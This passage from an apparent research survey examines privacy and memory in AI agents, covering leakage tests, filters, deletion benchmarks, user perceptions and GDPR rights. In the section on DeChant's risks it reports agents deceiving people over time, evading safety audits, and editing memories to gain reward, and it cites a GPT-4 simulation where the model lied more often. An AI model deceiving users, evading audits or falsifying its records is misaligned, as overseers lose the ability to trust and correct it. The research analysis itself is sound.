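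Even correct permissions don't solve the problem that MemJoin tests. The date, the booking code and the directory entry may each be fine to share, so a check on individual records would let all three through. Permissions also usually name people but not purposes. A manager in human resources may need to know about a medical appointment to approve an absence but should ignore it in a performance review, and a rule that simply gives human resources access allows both uses. A record such as "at the clinic from 10 to 11" creates a similar difficulty, because a colleague arranging a meeting should learn the time but not the place.

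### The model's own judgement

A model can, in principle, handle these cases, because it can consider a message's purpose and leave out part of a sentence. But instructions alone haven't made models do this reliably. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to be more cautious, it leaked less but also included less of what the recipient needed. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the agents always had a strong privacy instruction, but with every model and arrangement, about 80% or more of the runs still exposed something or missed a needed fact.

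Training models to protect privacy has had mixed results. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's leaks below 5% after 48 of the tasks by Mireshghallah and colleagues, compared with about 26% before training. Gupta and colleagues tested a different small model, which its developers had trained for contextual integrity, and it used 76.2% of the inappropriate facts. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can accidentally lead a model to bring up private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

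A filter that checks what the model has written catches many of its mistakes. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, one filter cut the use of inappropriate facts to about 6%, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter, but the share of needed facts that survived also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. Such a filter has no text to delete when a choice or a pattern reveals the fact.

Asking a model more forcefully to keep a secret can backfire. Fairoze and colleagues had models keep a number secret while they answered unrelated questions. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most emphatic instructions made the number easier to infer from the answers, apparently because the models avoided it so consistently. With a casual request for discretion, the answers revealed almost nothing about the number. The secrets were random digits, so the finding may not extend to a worry about a brother's job,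 which has no small set of possible values for a model to avoid.

Suppose Maya and Tom together ask the household assistant for a summer budget. A permission check would keep Maya's suspicion out of the prompt, so the assistant would plan on two salaries. A tactful friend who knew what Maya suspected might suggest putting some money aside, which is sensible for anyone and needs no explanation. To give that advice because of what Maya said, the assistant would need her record in the prompt, but then it might recommend so much caution that Tom would wonder why.

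## Inspecting, correcting and deleting memories of a person

Many of the mistakes an agent makes about a person would be easier to fix if that person could read and change what the agent had stored. DeChant argued in 2025 that users should be able to do this, though he worried at least as much about keeping agents under human control as about privacy.

### DeChant's risks and principles

DeChant names four risks of giving agents episodic memory. An agent can deceive people for longer if it can keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. It may retain things its user would rather it forgot, and a relative, a company or a government could then obtain them. It becomes harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance which experiences it will store or how it will reuse them. In his example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour, then tries to do the same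 when it needs to bake cookies, without understanding that the owner had permission to enter. Memory also helps an agent understand its own situation better, so it could learn when safety audits usually happen and evade them.

The evidence for these risks was thin in 2025, and DeChant accepts that some readers will find them speculative. For deception, he cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about memory, because a scratchpad for one task is very different from a record of past events. The privacy risk now has much better support, from the tests of what agents reveal to the wrong people.

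Memory also has safety benefits. People can't watch everything an agent does, but its records can help them monitor it, explain its actions, and check that a system sold for peaceful use isn't doing military work. DeChant adds that an agent's own past is unusually easy to withhold from it. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history isn't published anywhere.

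He proposes four principles:

1. People can interpret the memories, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. The memories have a format that lets users detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories once it has created them.

The ban on editing is meant to keep memories reliable as evidence. If an agent's reward depends on results it reports from memory, it could get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant acknowledges some tension between this ban and users' freedom to add and delete memories.

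### Where the principles run into trouble

A memory store can be too large to inspect even if it is written in plain English. In one test run reported in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. DeChant suggests letting people ask questions of the memory, such as "What was different this time?" But a language model would write the answers and might leave something out. Showing the records behind each answer would let people check it without reading the whole store.

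Taken literally, the ban on editing would rule out much of current practice. Mem0 and OpenClaw, for example, let a model change stored facts. Someone has to shorten the records, and few users would do it themselves every night. The best solution is to have a separate process write summaries as new records that cite their sources, and to give the agent no permission to alter the summaries or their sources. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Kumiho, that keeps every version of a record unchanged and uses movable tags to mark the current one. Anyone who doubts a summary can then look up the original.

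DeChant's call for users to have "complete control" over memories works best when there is only one user. Suppose Priya and her flatmate Jonas share an assistant. Jonas could delete the record of his promise to pay the electricity bill and add one in which Priya offers to pay it. DeChant also warns that one person could use a household robot to spy on the others, and complete control would let the spy decide which records survive. A better rule would let whoever made a statement withdraw it, let the person it describes dispute it, and let both see who had changed what. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, similarly limits each group member's authority over shared records by role. Such rules don't settle what happens when Priya wants to keep a record about Jonas that he wants deleted.

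Deletion can also destroy evidence. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice and its embarrassed user deletes the episode, the bank can't find out what happened. The best solution is to keep a separate log of the payment, the date and the authorisation, without the conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists further limits for such logs, including redacting fields, shortening retention and not collecting some data at all. These limits protect the user but make the auditor's job harder, because the reason for the payment may be in the conversation.

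Kumiho excludes outdated records from normal retrieval but keeps them for audits. That may satisfy someone who doesn't want an old relationship to come up in chat, but it won't help someone who fears that a former partner will get into the account. A button that only hides records therefore shouldn't be labeled "delete".

### What deletion has to reach

Suppose Leila asks her health assistant to forget that her father might be diabetic, and it deletes the record that says so. The information may remain in a summary of her family's health, in an old reply that suggested low-sugar recipes for his visit, and in the chat where she first mentioned it. If the assistant processes that chat again, it can recreate the record.

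Copies of a deleted memory can also remain where users can't see them. *Forget the Lineage* points out that deleted rows can stay in unused parts of a database, deleted embeddings can stay in index files, and backups keep everything. According to its reading of the code, Mem0 version 2.2.1 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. If an agent uses tools, the deleted information may also remain in logs or with outside services.

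In tests with two models, *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the raw record left as much information recoverable from the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, deleting it, and replacing it with a redaction marker worked equally well. The software therefore has to keep track of which summaries came from which records. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) reports that deletion can follow these links, but cautions that its results may not extend to systems that track the links incompletely.

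Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes a strict rule for finding every message that might contain a deleted fact. A reply depends on a message if the message was in the prompt when the model wrote the reply, or if the prompt contained something else that depended on it:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ written with m in the prompt

In her example, a user's first message gives Paris as their home. Replies 2, 4 and 8 had that message in their prompts, so deleting it also deletes those replies, while messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 stay. If each prompt includes the previous exchange, as is common in chatbots, every later message depends on the first and is deleted with it. Her system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the few past messages most similar to the new one. It still deletes replies that had the fact in the prompt but didn't use it.

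### Deletion in three chatbots

Ohrimenko also tried to remove facts from three commercial chatbots. The table gives the controls she describes in her paper of September 2026.

| Chatbot | What a user could delete | How the fact survived |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conversations and saved memories, but not single messages | The user asked in chat to forget it, and it reappeared in the next exchange |
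| Microsoft Copilot | Conversations and saved memories | It remained in the chat after the user had deleted the saved memory |
| Google Gemini | Conversations and single prompts | Replies elsewhere in the chat still pointed to it |

These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged her reports. She notes that OpenAI warns users that they may need to delete any chat in which they shared or mentioned the information. Finding all of those chats may be the hardest part for someone with two years of history. Deleting whole chats also removes much that the person may want to keep.

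### Asking an agent to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems carry out requests to forget made in conversation. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 simulated users and 135 requests. Each request concerns a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole category (such as everything medical), a period of time, a fact the user wants to replace, or a conclusion the user never stated but that follows from other facts.

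A system that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it. The researchers therefore made a second version of each conversation, with small talk in place of the request to forget, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the system could recall it in that version. They also checked whether the system kept unrelated facts and whether indirect questions, role play or other tricks could still extract the deleted one. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna.

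| System | Knew the fact without a request | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Simple retrieval | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-Mem | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
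| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

No system fully passed any request with this model. The best result with any of the three models tested was two of 135 requests, or 1.5%. The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. A system with an independent 80% chance of getting each of ten questions right would pass only about 11% of requests. But the table shows that most systems also failed at the basic task of no longer stating the fact.

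Many of the memory systems had no way to act on a request to forget. Simple retrieval stored the request like any other message, and SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. LangMem could delete facts, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also lost some it hadn't been asked to forget, including a user's street address. When DeepSeek's model had the whole conversation in its prompt, it often withheld the fact it had been asked to forget by claiming to know nothing, even about unrelated subjects.

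Systems handled requests to replace a fact much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value was usually still stored and came out under indirect questioning. A user who asks for their current address and gets the right answer would have no reason to suspect that the old one remains.

Xie and colleagues used invented conversations and tested requests made in chat, so their results are little evidence of how well a delete button in a settings page works. But they suggest that people shouldn't take an agent's reply of "I've forgotten that" as confirmation that the memory is gone.

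### Secrets that survive the deletion of every copy

Even a system that tracks every copy of a secret can't remove it if other records imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 such secrets into long invented conversations. In one, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company has hired a firm owned by the company's chief financial officer's wife. Someone could still work this out by combining the records of the contract, the firm's owner and her marriage.

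For a deletion to succeed, it has to remove every direct statement and also break every combination of other messages that implies the secret:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

Here X is the set of deleted messages, D contains the messages that state the secret, and each S is a smallest set of other messages that implies it. The average secret had about 16 such sets, but three well-chosen deletions were enough on average to remove at least one message from each.

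The researchers deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them. When models were shown the surviving evidence, they still identified 85% to 99% of the secrets in a multiple-choice test, depending on the memory system and model. A language model then deleted ten more messages from a list of 20 candidates, which left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting the right ten messages would have been enough to protect any of the secrets. The main problem was the search for candidates, which matched messages by their similarity to the request and found only about half of the evidence.

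Asking the assistant about a deleted secret is a poor way to check. After the extra deletions in the simplest store, one model answered correctly for 7.5% of the secrets through normal retrieval, but for 41.4% when it saw all the surviving evidence. The share that normal retrieval missed was therefore

(41.4 − 7.5) / 41.4 ≈ 82%

The researchers designed these trails of evidence, and ordinary secrets may leave fewer clues. The multiple-choice questions also included the secret as one of four options, so the results are most relevant to someone who already suspects the truth and wants to confirm it, such as a colleague who has heard a rumour about the contract.

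The agent could show the user which records still point to the secret and let them choose which to delete. The user may need the contract for work, so silently removing it could cause a new problem.

### How users picture chatbot memory

People can use these controls only if they know that the memory exists and roughly how it works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Most were well-educated students, so the study can't show how common their beliefs about memory are among users in general.

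Some participants thought that memory lasted for only one conversation. Others thought that their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group was closer to the truth in thinking that the system summarises what people write and stores selected points. Many admitted that they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. Participants had used several chatbots, so some of these beliefs may have been right for a product they knew well.

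Each misconception leads to a different mistake. Someone who thinks the memory ends with the conversation may open a new chat to erase a sensitive remark and never look for the stored record. Someone who thinks the remark has gone into training may see no point in deleting anything. A participant who understood the feature fairly well still doubted that deleting a memory on screen removed it from the company's database. The tests of forgetting suggest that this doubt is reasonable, although none examined a company's internal systems.

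Participants wanted to approve memories before the system stored them, see which ones had influenced an answer, and switch memory off for some chats. They also wanted to see and delete the system's inferences about them, along with its level of confidence. Approving every memory could become tiring. At the rate Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT conversations that produced memories, users would have been asked for approval about once every 11 messages. Asking only about inferences and sensitive facts would interrupt them less often.

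### Rights over stored data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must uphold these rights.

| Article | Right or duty | What it could mean for an agent's memory |
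|---|---|---|
| 5 | Data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date | The controller has to deal with stale records |
| 15 | People can get a copy of their data | The copy should include stored memories |
| 16 | People can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed | A user can add a statement to a misleading record |
| 17 | People can have data erased on certain grounds | Summaries that still identify them count too |
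| 18 | People can restrict the use of data while the controller checks a disputed fact | The agent stops relying on the record for the time being |
| 19 | The controller must tell recipients about corrections and erasures, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Other services that received the record should hear about the change |

These rights are relevant to most of the users whom Dash and colleagues studied, since 91% had personal data in their ChatGPT memories and 54% had data from the specially protected categories, according to GPT-4o's labels. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims, so a company may be able to keep some evidence for the bank in the invoice case.

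The law is less clear about what an agent infers. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, so the examiner's comments were data about the candidate. The same reasoning would seem to cover an assistant's note that a user is anxious. But in *YS and Others* (2014), the court had held that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. Both cases interpreted the GDPR's predecessor. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that people have too little control over inferences about them, and proposed a right to reasonable inferences.

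Suppose Tom asks the household assistant for everything it has stored about him. Maya's suspicion is information about Tom, but it also reveals what she thinks and what she said in confidence. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the copy he receives must not adversely affect the rights of others, which might justify leaving her remark out. Even a notice that the assistant had withheld something would point to Maya, because nobody else shares the account. If she ran the assistant on her own computer, the GDPR might not apply to her, since it excludes purely personal or household activities.

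### When a person disputes a record of their own mind

A wrong date of birth is simple to correct. Suppose instead that Omar says he hates owing money, his assistant records "Omar is afraid of debt", and Omar objects. The changes he can ask for depend on what the record states.

| Record | Omar's objection | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 June Omar said he hates owing money" | "I never said that" | Check the chat, and remove the record if he's right |
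| "Omar is afraid of debt" | "I'm not afraid, I just think interest is a waste" | Replace the inference with his own explanation |
| "In June Omar wanted to avoid all loans" | "I'd take one now" | Keep the June record as history and add his current view |

People usually know their own minds better than an assistant does, but they aren't always right or candid about them. Omar might deny a fear that his family sees whenever a bill arrives. *Nowak* helps somewhat here, because the court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. A candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after an exam, because the errors accurately show what the candidate knew that day.

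If the assistant uses the record only to decide how to help Omar, it should normally accept his own account. It gains little by insisting that he is afraid, and a mistaken belief about his fears could distort its advice for years. But if someone later needs to know why the assistant advised against a loan in June, the original inference is evidence and should stay available alongside Omar's objection. Under Article 18, Omar could require the company to stop most uses of the record while it checked whether the inference was accurate.

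The assistant also needs to store the correction. If it only deletes "afraid of debt" and keeps the remark from June, the next round of consolidation may draw the same conclusion. A line such as "Omar says he avoids debt because of the interest, not out of fear" would give the model evidence against it.
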